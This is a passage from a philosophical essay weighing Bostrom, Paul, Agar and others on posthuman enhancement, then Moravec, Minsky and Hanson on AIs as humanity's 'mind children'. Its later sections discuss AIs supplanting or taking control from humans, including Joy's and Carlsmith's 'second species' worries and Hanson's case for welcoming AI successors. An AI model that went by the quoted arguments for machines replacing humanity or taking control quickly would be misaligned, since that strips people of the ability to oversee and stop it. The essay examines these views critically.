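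Bostrom gives more weight to the judgment of people who are already old. Researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. About 41% would give up none, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. People who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up significantly more. Similarly, many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning a "Millian best-judge argument", after John Stuart Mill. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both.

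The same reasoning applies to cognition. Bostrom thinks, from anecdotes and his own observation, that gifted people are at least as eager to improve their gifts as everyone else. A talented musician usually practises more than someone with no ear for music. Fame and money might explain this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints but no audience. He guesses that the most gifted would still be at least as likely as the others to work hard. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value in this way. If gains in ability are rewarding throughout the human range, it would be a strange coincidence for them to stop being rewarding exactly at the top.

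The point about coincidence seems right, but the evidence for the trend is thin. Bostrom notes that talented people may have become talented because they wanted it so badly. If so, their desire for more talent is very weak evidence that talent is valuable. A violinist can also vouch only for the abilities she has, and perhaps guess at slightly greater ones, so she can't vouch for music that no human brain could follow. Mill requires judges to have experienced both of the pleasures they compare, and nobody has been both human and posthuman.

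The argument works better for longer life, because people can choose it a year at a time. If a healthy woman of 90 wants another healthy year, and at 91 she wants another, then someone who has lived that long has judged each step. She might reach 170 this way without having to guess what 170 is like, and she could stop whenever she had had enough. But people close to death may fear it irrationally, which would make them worse judges of an extra year.

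Bostrom says that his argument is "not meant to be deductive" and that it is defeasible, so further information or better reasoning could overturn it. Something may not be worth having even if the best available judges all want it. He illustrates this with a dispositional theory of value, of the kind the philosopher David Lewis defended. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. Today's best judges meet none of these conditions, and they might change their minds if they knew more.

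### The tribe in the valley

Bostrom also gives an argument that does not rely on judges. He imagines a tribe that has lived in a deep, narrow valley for as long as anyone remembers. A sage who lives on the mountainside tells them that he has climbed to the top of the ridge and seen plains, lakes, forests, rivers and the sea. He suggests it is reasonable to suppose that so vast a land holds resources of enormous value. The valley stands for all the lives possible with human capacities, and the land beyond it for the lives possible with posthuman capacities. The larger space contains far more thoughts, feelings and careers, so there seems little reason to suppose that all the best ones lie in the small part we already occupy.

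This argument is persuasive but incomplete. The best item in a large collection is at least as good as the best item in any part of it, and often better, but the worst item is also at least as bad as the worst in any part. Suppose, for illustration, that human lives range in value from −10 to +10 and posthuman lives from −1,000 to +1,000, with lives spread evenly across each range. The best posthuman life is then a hundred times better than the best human life and the worst is a hundred times worse, but a life picked at random from either range has an expected value of zero.

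So the valley comparison supports Bostrom's claim that *some* posthuman lives would be very good, which is all he concludes from it, but it doesn't show which ones. He would reply that people would try to choose the good lives rather than choose at random, but to do that they would need some idea of which lives are good.

The sage's report is also more useful than any evidence we have about posthuman life, because he climbed the ridge, looked and came back. The villagers know in advance what would count as a resource, since they will still need water, timber and fish if they move to the plains. If crossing the ridge turned people into fish, the sea would suit them well once they arrived, but that would not obviously be a reason for a villager to go.

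### Nobody has come back

Adults can speak credibly to children about love because they used to be children. A woman of forty can remember thinking at ten that love was silly, and can say that she didn't understand it. A child can also watch older sisters and cousins fall in love and see that most of them do reasonably well. No one can give similar evidence about posthuman life, or for the claim that AIs will reach higher goods than humans can conceive.

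Bostrom opens his paper with the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley's remark that if we knew what it was to be an angel for one hour, we would return to even the brightest throne on Earth with more loathing than we would now feel on entering a dungeon. Berkeley had never been an angel, so he could not have known this from experience.

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* tries to supply the missing testimony about posthuman life. Its narrator reminds the reader of the best moment of her life and of how quickly the "softly-falling soot" of ordinary life settled on it afterwards. He calls that moment "a beckoning scintilla at most". If her lowest and highest points are eight kilometres apart, he says, his home is a million light-years up. Porter (2017) points out in *Bioethics and Transhumanism* that the narrator also admits that words such as "happy" and "bliss" describe human experience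 and don't fit what he feels. The letter is moving, and it may well make a reader want more than she has. But it provides very little evidence of what posthuman life is like, because a human wrote it, just as a ten-year-old would not learn much about marriage by writing a letter from his future married self.

Puberty lets people understand love but also makes them want it, so adults' enthusiasm for love could come from knowledge or just from a change of taste. Smokers, too, have experienced life with and without cigarettes, and many would hate to give them up. Adults are more credible about love than smokers are about cigarettes because they can give some of their reasons in terms a child already accepts, such as having someone who is kind to you, laughs at the same things and stays when you are ill. Some posthuman goods would pass this test, since we can already see why it would be good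 to have no arthritis or to remember a friend's stories. An emotion with no human counterpart would fail it, because nobody could explain to us what was good about it.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why this matters for rational choice. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like until she has it. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what she most cares about and her sense of who she is. Having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. Paul also imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and love their new lives, and they tell you that you can't understand until you try it.

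Under standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value. To decide this way whether to become a vampire, based on what it would be like for her, she needs to assign a value to living as one. She can't, because she can't imagine the experience. She also has to decide whether to count her current preferences or the ones she would have as a vampire, since she may be disgusted by blood now but would love it then. Friends who are already vampires can't settle this for her, because they judge with vampires' tastes.

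Paul's solution is for a person to ask instead whether she wants to *discover* what the new life is like and who she would become, whatever that turns out to be. It may be equally reasonable to say yes or no.

Gaining posthuman emotions seems a clear case of transformative experience, and a harder one than Paul's vampire example, because no friends have already made the change. On her account, a person could reasonably choose it out of curiosity, but not because they had worked out that it would feel wonderful. This fits one side of transhumanism well. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, quotes Bostrom on the quest to "explore hitherto inaccessible realms of value", which sounds like a reason Paul would accept, but the *Letter* promises much more than exploration.

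Paul's argument applies only to choices that depend on what a life would feel like. A woman might want to live to 170 to see her great-grandchildren grow up or to finish a history of Portugal, and either is a good reason even if she doesn't know what being 170 feels like. People also rely on other people's results, as patients do when deciding whether to have an unfamiliar operation. Such results might eventually help people make choices about posthuman capacities, but there are no results yet.

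### Species-relativism and the clover

Agar thinks that even if a reliable witness came back and said that posthuman life was marvellous, this might give us no reason to want it. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* describes Agar's 2007 criticism of Bostrom, which compares him to someone willing to buy a house without seeing it. Bostrom argued that posthuman goods could already be among our values, because we would value them if properly acquainted with them. This is plausible for someone who loves music but has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor. But posthumans with a keen sense of smell might take a refined pleasure in the scent of dog excrement, and we have no reason to accept that as one of our values, or to alter our children so that they enjoy it.

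Presumably, the Mass satisfies an interest the music lover already has, while enjoying the smells a dog enjoys would require a new interest. Romantic love is somewhere in between, because it grows out of affection, which children feel, and adds a desire they don't have.

Agar's book *Humanity's End* (2010) turns this into a general position, which he calls species-relativism. Its argument against radical enhancement runs roughly as follows:

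1. Some experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another.
2. Radical enhancement would probably turn us into beings of a different kind.
3. So even if posthumans would be right to treasure their lives, this need not give us a reason to become like them.
4. We might also lose experiences and ways of living that we are right to treasure now.

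Agar doesn't have to claim that posthuman lives would be worse than ours, and he can accept that the returning witness is sincere.

The objection about the clover and the rhododendron is similar to this view but simpler: neither plant misses out by not being the other, and perhaps the same goes for humans and posthumans. Bostrom replies that plants have no interests in the literal sense, and that most reasons a person has as a human being last only as long as she is one. Her need for sleep gives her a reason to sleep, but not a reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need it. He also asks what the natural purpose of a human being could be. If it were to spread one's genes, replacing those genes would defeat it, but he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks this makes a life good. If it were to develop one's reason, as Aristotle held, a posthuman could do that at least as well as we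 can.

This deals with the botanical version, in which a thing's kind determines what is good for it. It does less to answer Agar, who can say that human goods depend on what humans care about. Bostrom himself partly defines a person's interests by what she is interested in, or would be under certain conditions. His example of sleep is an easy one because few people would mind losing the need for it. The parents Agar describes, who dread ceasing to care about their children, would take little comfort from learning that they would then have no reason to care. Bostrom accepts that individuals can have such "categorical" interests, which give them a reason to avoid changes that would remove the interest. He denies only that human nature gives everyone such interests.

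The first premise of species-relativism is a weak point. The boundary between species depends on ancestry and breeding, which seems an odd place for the value of friendship to stop, since people and dogs enjoy each other's company. A more natural view is that goods become less relevant to us as the beings who enjoy them become less like us, and Agar's later position is closer to this. *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) defends moderate enhancement, which raises our abilities to levels within or not far beyond the present human range. Agar accepts that much greater powers might be more useful, but he doubts that they would be more worth having for their own sake, partly because we value achievements that we can imagine ourselves accomplishing. A slightly faster marathon runner is exciting to watch, but someone who covered the distance in ten minutes might interest us mainly as a piece of engineering.

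If Agar is right, gains in ability become less rewarding a little beyond the human maximum because our sympathies are suited to human achievements. Bostrom partly answers this by assuming a society of posthumans, who could presumably follow one another's achievements as we follow ours. He also points out that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. These points should reassure someone who worries about being bored or lonely as a posthuman, but they don't give her a reason to become one if she is content as she is.

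### Whether an unknown can be a reason

Holm (2017), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, asks whether a posthuman future is a good future that we ought to pursue. A future could be good without our having any reason to pursue it, for example if we had no way of knowing beforehand that it was good. Vaccari thinks that this is our situation. He calls his target the "posthuman beneficence argument", the claim that we should become posthuman because posthumanity would be better, and he attacks it in steps:

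1. The only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that it would be better than staying human.
2. To say that it would be better, we must be able to compare the two, so posthuman life has to continue values that we understand and widely share.
3. Posthumanity would be the combined result of countless separate choices, by people with different values and in changing circumstances.
4. So nobody can say what we would be agreeing to.
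5. And "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason, let alone a good one".

Vaccari argues that a person can agree to try kite-surfing without having done it, because she can state her reasons: it is safe, she likes flying and she enjoys a bit of risk. She can't give such reasons for choosing a future whose contents nobody can specify.

Step 5 is too strong if it means that people may never act on what they don't know. Governments pay for basic research without knowing what it will find, and emigrants leave for countries they have never seen, although they usually have some idea of the odds from earlier research and earlier emigrants. Step 3 is a good objection to anyone who wants to steer the whole species towards a posthuman future. It is much less of a problem for a woman deciding whether to take a drug that stops ageing, since she doesn't need to predict what everyone else's descendants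 will value. The 2008 paper mostly defends choices like hers.

Greater capacities may also fail to make life better, which Vaccari calls the Cynthia objection, after an example in a book by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and colleagues. Cynthia has great empathy and emotional intelligence. She could have been a kind social worker, but she is a con artist who sells non-existent properties to vulnerable retirees. Bostrom would say that capacities, like health and money, are normally good to have, even though a rich man may be murdered for his wallet. Vaccari replies that it is hard to say what "normally" means here. For posthumans this is a fair complaint, because Bostrom has to stipulate a society that suits them about as well as ours suits us, and he says this is not a prediction.

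Vaccari argues that conservatives who oppose enhancement because it will lead to an appalling posthuman future are also relying on an unknown. Children who can't understand love also can't understand what is wrong with some of the things adults do, so if we are like them, our ignorance doesn't favour either side.

Rubin thinks the words transhumanists use to promise healthier, happier and longer lives, which nearly everyone wants, will change in meaning. Doctors may first connect brains to machines so that paralysed people can move again. Once such connections are common, people may eventually regard living without one as a disability. The meanings of moral words change too. We admire the wish to be a better person because it is hard to become one, and Rubin doubts that we would admire it in someone who could buy an upgrade. By the time posthumans arrive, "healthier" and "happier" may mean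 something we can't understand, and allegiance to that future begins to look like "an article of faith". Rubin takes it as an unintended admission of this that Bostrom had compared worries about surviving radical change to worries about surviving into heaven.

He also accuses transhumanism of nihilism, because it rejects every fixed standard and leaves only the will to overcome whatever limits currently exist. This seems unfair to the milder proposals. Anyone can understand the purpose of curing a bad knee, and people may have good reason to make a first change even if they can't say where later changes would lead. The accusation is more plausible against people who say that the final outcome justifies the changes leading to it and also that nobody can understand that outcome.

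Rubin also shows what can go wrong when someone treats adults as children. David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, believes we should seek out any creatures suffering elsewhere in the cosmos and end their suffering. Rubin asks us to imagine such a rescue fleet arriving here, with plans to rebuild human psychology so that everyone is always happy. Most people would be alarmed. The visitors could compare this alarm to a child's fear of the dentist, and we would have no way to check whether they were right. Rubin writes, "Any sufficiently advanced act of benevolence is indistinguishable from malevolence." A child at the dentist is at least with parents who have shown for years that they care about her, whereas we would have no such history with the visitors.

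### The claimed continuity with humanism

Transhumanists often present their goals as a continuation of Enlightenment humanism. They say they share its respect for reason, freedom and progress, and add technology to its traditional tools of education and culture. Porter argues that this continuity is reassuring only if values are fixed, and that they are not. Communities already disagree about what counts as health or enhancement, and the meanings change over time. If posthumans were as far above us as we are above beetles, someone we now call enhanced might seem merely normal to them, and someone we call normal might seem disabled.

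The technologies can change the standard people use to judge them. Porter borrows the philosopher Ciano Aydin's example of a brain implant that stores extra information. The implant improves memory if memory means storing and retrieving data, but that idea of memory comes largely from computers. People who use the implant may gradually come to think that a good memory is whatever the implant provides, and will then report that theirs has improved. This is a serious difficulty for the best-judge argument, because the change that is supposed to qualify the judges also alters their standard.

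Porter adds that transhumanists want to "have it all", and that this may be incoherent. He cites the philosopher Susan Levin's argument that aspiration depends on contrast, because people can only aspire to what they feel they lack. In the *Letter*, the tragedy that remains in Utopia is a melting snowman, which is barely a tragedy. Bostrom has a reasonable reply. He suggests that for differently built minds, degrees of pleasure might serve the same purpose as our scale from pain to pleasure. A posthuman could then have better and worse days, and want more of the better ones, without ever being miserable. Porter also claims that beauty and equality can't both be maximized, because beauty has to stand out against something plainer. Winning a race probably does require that kind of contrast, but it is less clear that beauty does, since a valley full of wild flowers isn't ugly just because every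 flower in it is lovely.

His point about continuity is harder to answer. The comparison with children is reassuring because children and adults have so much in common. They live in the same houses, laugh at some of the same jokes and love some of the same people, so the child has grounds for trusting what the adult says about adult life. The more wonderful and alien posthuman life is, the weaker this comparison becomes, because a human's view of it would be closer to a beetle's view of human life.

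Bostrom's best answer, in a passage that Rubin paraphrases, is that we may need to explore posthuman life in small steps to understand its values at all. People who had gone a little further could then describe what they found to people much like themselves, as a thirteen-year-old girl might to her ten-year-old sister. The explorers' tastes would have changed somewhat, but others could question them, compare their accounts and decline to follow. This requires some people to remain similar enough to the explorers to understand their reports, and free to stay as they are if they don't like what they hear.

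## Machines as humanity's children: Moravec, Minsky and Hanson

Hans Moravec casts present-day humans as the parent, whereas the comparisons so far have cast them as the child. A mother can be glad that her daughter's life goes well without living it or even understanding much of it, so worries about identity and imagination matter less here. The main question is whether machines would be our children in a sense that gives us a parent's reasons to be glad.

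### Moravec's genetic takeover

Moravec, who ran a robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, begins *Mind Children* (1988) with the history of inheritance. For most of it, living things passed on only their DNA, which natural selection improved slowly and blindly. Then some animals evolved the ability to learn within a lifetime, and later to teach one another by example and through language. Humans now inherit a large stock of culture as well as their genes, and they store that culture in their heads, libraries and computers. In *After Life* (1989), his adaptation of the book, Moravec writes that people using modern technology rediscover in years what biological evolution took millions of years to produce.

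Culture has so far needed people to keep it going, but machines do more of this work each year. Moravec expects them eventually to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help. When they can, he would consider the "genetic takeover" complete. Culture will be able to pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA will be "out of a job".

Moravec based his timetable for computers to match the brain on the retina, which produces about ten million results a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions to compute each result, or a billion instructions per second. He assumed that the whole brain does 10,000 times as much, a compromise because it has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Computing costs were falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years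 and a personal computer in forty. At that rate, an error of a factor of ten in his estimate would move the date by only about seven years.

Even if all of this is right, whether we should welcome being replaced depends on what replaces us and what happens to us afterwards. Moravec regards the machines as family. He writes that today's machines need the care of newborns but will mature. In *Robot* (1999) he calls intelligent machines "children of our minds" and says they will share our goals and values. The bookseller Blackwell's synopsis adds that we will want them to outdistance us because they are our children.

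Moravec observed that when people die, their genes usually survive in their relatives, but most of what they learned is lost. A pianist's daughter, for example, has to start with scales. Machines could inherit that learning directly, which makes calling them our children more than a figure of speech. Someone who cares more about her knowledge than her genes might reasonably see them as better heirs than her biological children. But she would have to value the knowledge regardless of who had it, and many people teach their children the piano mainly because they love the children.

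### The option of going along

Moravec himself did not want to be left behind. He found it disappointing to think of being "grandly upstaged" by our artificial progeny, and imagined long-lived humans staring stupidly at machines as they explained their discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering wouldn't help much, he thought, because a superhuman made of protein and neurons would still be a second-rate kind of robot. So he proposed moving the mind out of the brain.

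In Moravec's imagined operation, the patient stays awake throughout. A robot surgeon opens her skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on her brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models this layer, adjusting it until its signals almost exactly match the tissue's. The patient is given a button. While she holds it down, electrodes replace the tissue's signals with the program's. She presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference. When she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the replaced cells and moves down to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, although she has never lost her train of thought. The surgeon withdraws its hand, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, she opens her eyes in a new body in the style and colour she chose.

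The button tests only whether the patient notices a change, and Agar pointed out that she might not notice if her mind were slowly disappearing. Moravec replies in *Dualism Through Reductionism* that a person is the pattern and process in her head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly".

Even if she survives the operation, she won't stay as she was for long. Moravec expects her to speed up her thoughts a thousandfold, then delay boredom so that she can tolerate the speed. He also expects her to exchange skills and memories with other minds, until she remembers mostly other people's experiences and the concept of identity loses its present meaning. Under Bostrom's much more cautious conditions, a person keeps her old memories and many of her old relationships.

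Moravec's wish to join the machines also fits badly with the language of parenthood. A father who is proud that his daughter plays the violin better than he does rarely wants surgery to match her. Moravec has every right to his wish, but he would have less reason for it if being outdone were as welcome as he suggests.

People who decline it have mixed prospects in *Robot*. According to *The Futurist* (1999), Moravec thought humanity might begin a long, idyllic retirement as early as 2050, with robots doing all the work and providing unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure. But the robots would be so far ahead of us that we might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. Bernal had imagined his human zoo seventy years earlier. In the Blackwell's synopsis, mass unemployment comes first, then comfort, and then robots supplant us.

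### Minsky's two kinds of children

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). Most of the article is about repairing people. Medicine has raised average lifespans but not the maximum, which Minsky puts at about 115 years, so he expects us to replace worn-out organs and eventually every part of the brain. By doing this, he says, we will make ourselves into machines. He therefore sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace us, and prefers to think of them as our "mind-children". He concludes that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

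Minsky uses "mind-children" both for people who survive the replacement of their brains and for new minds that engineers build from scratch. He spends most of the article on how existing people could live on, but then asks questions about new beings: what our mind-children should know, how many we should produce and who should decide what they are like. A reader who likes the idea of living longer may think she has also agreed to successors.

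Minsky did not want the old to make way for the young either. In his informal polls, at least three-quarters of the audience felt that lives were already too long, and it worried him that so many people were resigned to dying. Some told him that the old must die so that the young can clear out worn-out ideas. He was unconvinced, because he feared that human intellect was nearing its limits whichever generation was in charge.

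The same ambiguity appears in a recent story from Silicon Valley. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner party where the guests all worked in AI. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host told them how amazing it was to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could simply upload their consciousnesses instead. But an upload, if it works, continues the parent's life, so this plan would produce no children, whether biological or "mind children".

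### Hanson's literal descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, drops the metaphor. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), published in Quillette, he says that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". His argument runs as follows:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least the last ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture.
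3. We are giving AIs cultural traits such as laughter, love, art, law and liberty, because we want them to share our world.
4. AIs will tend to pass these traits on to the better AIs they help to build, so they carry your genes and are your descendants.
5. Natural selection generally favours instincts that favour one's descendants, even very strange ones.
6. So treating AIs as rivals to fight is an evolutionary mistake.

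*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of culture as something that copies itself and evolves), argues that Hanson fails to distinguish memes from genes. This seems right, because step 5 is plausible mainly for DNA. Parental instincts evolved because parents who had them left more copies of their DNA, and a world of machines would contain no DNA. Moravec acknowledges this more openly, describing DNA as having lost a race to a new kind of competitor.

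Hanson's definition of "genes" has odd results. Suppose an army kills everyone in a city, moves into the houses, and keeps the city's music, laws and festivals. By his definition, the soldiers now carry many of the citizens' genes, yet nobody would call them the citizens' descendants. Hanson expects nothing so violent, but then his scenario is reassuring because it is peaceful, and the claim of ancestry adds little. It is also unclear why anyone should do what natural selection favours.

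Hanson also compares AI to settling space. Someone might want to forbid people to leave Earth because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would one day dominate us. Hanson says this is a mistake, because the space people don't exist yet and would be our descendants as much as future Earth people. He allows that taking sides might make sense once both groups exist. But people often plan for rivals who don't exist yet. A baker may reasonably decline to train an apprentice who will open a shop across the road. The settlers' children would also be human, and whether AIs would be is in dispute.

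Hanson has a better argument, which is that every generation gives way to people whose values differ from its own. This argument doesn't depend on what counts as a gene. In a discussion that Lantz describes in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson says that our ancestors adopted farmers' values under pressure from their circumstances, and that wealth has since let us drift partly back to foragers' values. He says we are now "hyper-farmers" at work, with its hierarchies and obedience, and foragers at home, with our travel and art. His most confident prediction is that our descendants will adapt to their circumstances too. When another participant worried about AIs that only wanted profit, Hanson replied that people already want profit.

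In September 2025, Hanson applied this reasoning to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that knowing the process that shaped a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in new conditions. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the day the book came out, Hanson objects that this would count equally against any descendants changed by selection or training. He argues that if we can't predict what they will want, and they will be more powerful than we are, we would have to prevent every future that involves much change.

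This is a serious challenge to anyone who fears strange values only when machines have them. The best answer is probably that children don't start from nothing. A baby born in the year 2300 will presumably still want food and company, and its culture will have to accommodate those wants. A machine starts with whatever its builders manage to give it. Hanson thinks they will give it a lot. He may be right, but that depends on how well the training works, which we can't learn from watching generations of human children.

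We should also be careful about approving of past changes because, like Paul's vampires, we judge them by preferences that the changes themselves gave us. Few people today wish that foragers had prevented farming, but the foragers might have wanted to.

### Why parents accept being succeeded

Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, and often hope their children will surpass them. Several features of family life could explain this, and some of them also apply to machines.

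We would certainly cause the machines to exist, but that is a weak reason for affection, since people cause many things they feel no affection for. It is also unclear whose children the machines would be. A few companies build the most capable systems, and to most of the world's eight billion people such a system is more like a neighbour's child, whom one can wish well without making him one's heir. Hanson would say that everyone contributes through culture. He has a point, because language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, but most of the writers didn't know their work would be used this way.

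Resemblance is a stronger point in the machines' favour than it was in 1988, when Moravec expected a robot that could think and act like a human "however inhuman it may be in physical or mental detail". A system that has learned from our novels and jokes resembles us, at least in conversation. Parents can love a child who doesn't much resemble them, as adoptive parents know, but there must be a conscious being to love. Leithauser, reviewing *Mind Children* in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), noticed that Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as names for a robot's success and danger signals, then drops the quotation marks and writes as if the robot felt them. If machines feel nothing, nobody inherits anything. Minsky impatiently rejected arguments that machines must lack some vital spark. He was entitled to, but he didn't show that a machine would have experiences.

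Parents and children normally feel affection for each other, and this is probably what does most to make succession bearable. Moravec was optimistic about the robots' side of this. In a 1995 Wired interview archived by Elon University, he said that in the long term robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. He also described how to make a robot kind: a program models the feelings of the people nearby and sends the robot a trouble signal whenever it detects distress, so that the robot learns to avoid causing it. That might produce considerate behaviour, but the robot could also learn to avoid people who are often upset. On the human side, parents come to love a child over years of looking after it, whereas a development team tests a system for some months and then replaces it with the next version.

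The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes the novelist David Brin's remark that every generation creates new minds that start out less intelligent, and adds that making good people is the problem parents have always had. But parents have a much easier job than engineers, because a baby already tends to want its parents' approval.

In the comfortable retirement Moravec describes, machines support humanity as grown children often support the parents they once depended on. But a retired father also has a pension, a vote, friends his own age and a court to go to if his son empties his bank account, so people outside the family can protect him if his son stops caring about him. If machines ran the whole economy and the courts, retired humans would have nobody but the machines to turn to. On this point, Moravec's comparison of retired humans to pets is more accurate than his comparison to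 parents.

Because generations overlap, parents have time to teach their children and to change their minds about how much to hand over. Machines could share the world with us for decades, as in Moravec's timetable and Hanson's picture of steady economic growth, or they could take control quickly. The comparison with a family supports only a slow handover, and only if humans could still stop it partway through.

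Parents usually choose to have children, and their choice leaves other people's lives and families much as they were. Creating successors to the whole of humanity would affect everyone, including people who want ordinary grandchildren. So Minsky's question about who should decide the attributes of our mind-children has no parallel in most families.

Machines would therefore be like children in that people would have made them, they would somewhat resemble us, and they might live alongside us for a long time. But a parent's calm about being succeeded is best justified by children's affection and the protection they give in old age. Whether machines offered these would depend on how people built them and what powers people kept for themselves, not on whether we call them children.

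### A parent's death and the end of a population

Even if the machines loved us, being replaced by them would also differ from being outlived by our children. When a woman of 85 dies and leaves three grandchildren, humanity goes on much as before. Parents accept death partly because they would die whether or not they had children. Their children don't cause their death, and give them something that lasts beyond it. If humans disappear because successors arrive, a parent's acceptance of death is a poor model.

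Minsky mentions an animal that fits replacement better than human families do. The Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but removing a certain gland makes it eat again and live twice as long. Minsky says evolution may favour offspring that don't have to compete with living parents. He doesn't present the octopus as a model for human families, since he wants to prevent this kind of death.

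The two kinds of ending can come apart in either direction:

| | Present individuals live on | Present individuals die |
|---|---|---|
| **The human population continues** | People live for centuries alongside others | Ordinary succession |
| **The human population ends** | Everyone uploads and survives it | Machines succeed the last humans |

Moravec's future belongs in the lower left of this table, as Leithauser saw. Swinburne wrote that men are mortal but man is not, which describes ordinary succession, where people die but the population continues. Leithauser says that Moravec turns this around, because individuals become deathless while the species vanishes. That applies only to those who go along with Moravec's plan, and only if the transfer works. Those who stay behind could lose both their lives and the population, which parents have never had to accept merely because their children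 grew up.

In *Future Generations*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she shares with Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard imagines learning that no more children will ever be born. She finds this more horrifying than her own death, or even the eventual deaths of everyone she knows. Hanson agrees that it is horrifying, but he could reply that machine descendants would count as further generations. If a company announced on the day of the last human birth that its robots would carry on, some people would be relieved that someone would continue humanity's projects and read its books, but a couple who had hoped for a baby probably would not be.

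People who object to extinction only because it brings suffering and early death could accept machine successors if everyone now alive lived well and nobody died early. But their position doesn't depend on the comparison with parenthood, since someone with no children and no interest in machines could hold it too.

### Joy, Carlsmith and the charge of prejudice

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known early objection. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he traces his anxiety to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Kurzweil told Searle that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy then read Moravec's *Robot* and drew attention to its comparison of robots in a free market to the North American mammals that wiped out most of South America's marsupials. Moravec bases his prediction of what superior machines would do to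 us on a case where the newcomers were not the offspring of the animals they displaced, and he uses the family comparison only to say how we should feel about it.

Joy also thought that robots would in no sense be our children, and that a robotic existence would probably not be like a human one in any sense we understand. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. His denial of kinship is about as speculative as Moravec's confidence, and "in no sense" looks too strong given that some systems learn from human writing. But his worry about competition doesn't depend on that denial, because relatives can also compete.

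The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less certain than either of them. He opens *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays on how agents with different values should treat one another, with the "second species" argument. It holds that advanced AIs would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary, though Carlsmith admits the argument is far from airtight. In the same essay he discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for many summers and loved them, until one killed and ate him. Treadwell's affection was sincere, but it gave him no information about the bears. Calling machines our children may likewise make us kinder to them without changing how they treat us.

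Hanson thinks people don't justify such fears enough. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, another 2023 essay, he suggests that we are so willing to "other" AIs partly out of prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly out of fear of change. Most people would now be ashamed to reject a human stranger for his looks or ancestry, so on this view anyone who prefers a human future should be able to say what is better about it.

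Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible, because people who fear AI are often afraid of killing and theft, which they object to in humans too. Hanson expects AIs to behave about as well as people do, because designers will fit them into roughly human social roles and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued for this nearly enough. Still, Carlsmith accepts that Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort". Someone who trusts neither nature nor intelligence to produce good values may want to fix the values of the entire future herself, which is an alarming ambition in anyone. Good parents don't try to decide everything their children will ever care about, and if machines really were our children, we would owe them some freedom to disagree with us.

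The demand for a defence of partiality is also a problem for Hanson's own comparison. A mother cares more about her son than about the cleverer boy next door, and she doesn't think she has to prove that her son is better. If this kind of preference is prejudice, it makes no difference whether AIs are our descendants or visitors from another star, and Hanson's "main point" gives us no reason to welcome them. If the preference is legitimate, people may ask which beings are close enough to them to deserve it. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* would include humans and leave machines out. Hanson includes both because they share a culture, and he would have to persuade people that sharing a culture with a machine matters to them in the way that having a child does.

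## Humanity as an adolescent species: Ord, MacAskill and Amodei

Writers who compare humanity to an adolescent mostly want to warn about its new powers or to say how much of its history is still ahead. Someone could accept both points and still want humans to stay human forever. Occasionally, though, the comparison expresses a view about what humanity ought to become, and that view needs separate arguments.

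### How old humanity is

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses figures from the fossil record: mammalian species typically last around a million years, and he puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years. On the scale of an 80-year life, that makes humanity 16, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble".

William MacAskill puts humanity's age at 300,000 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*, a summary of his 2022 book. On Ord's scale that makes humanity 24, slightly older than the "imprudent teenager" of MacAskill's own metaphor. But the result depends much more on how long we assume humanity will last. *Homo erectus*, a close relative of ours, lasted almost two million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion.

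| Span that counts as one 80-year life | Age if humanity is 200,000 years old | Age if humanity is 300,000 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 16 years | 24 years |
| 2 million years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1 billion years | 6 days | 9 days |

Ord calls humanity an adolescent in one chapter, but in the introduction, where he is thinking of longer spans of time, he says it is in its "earliest infancy."

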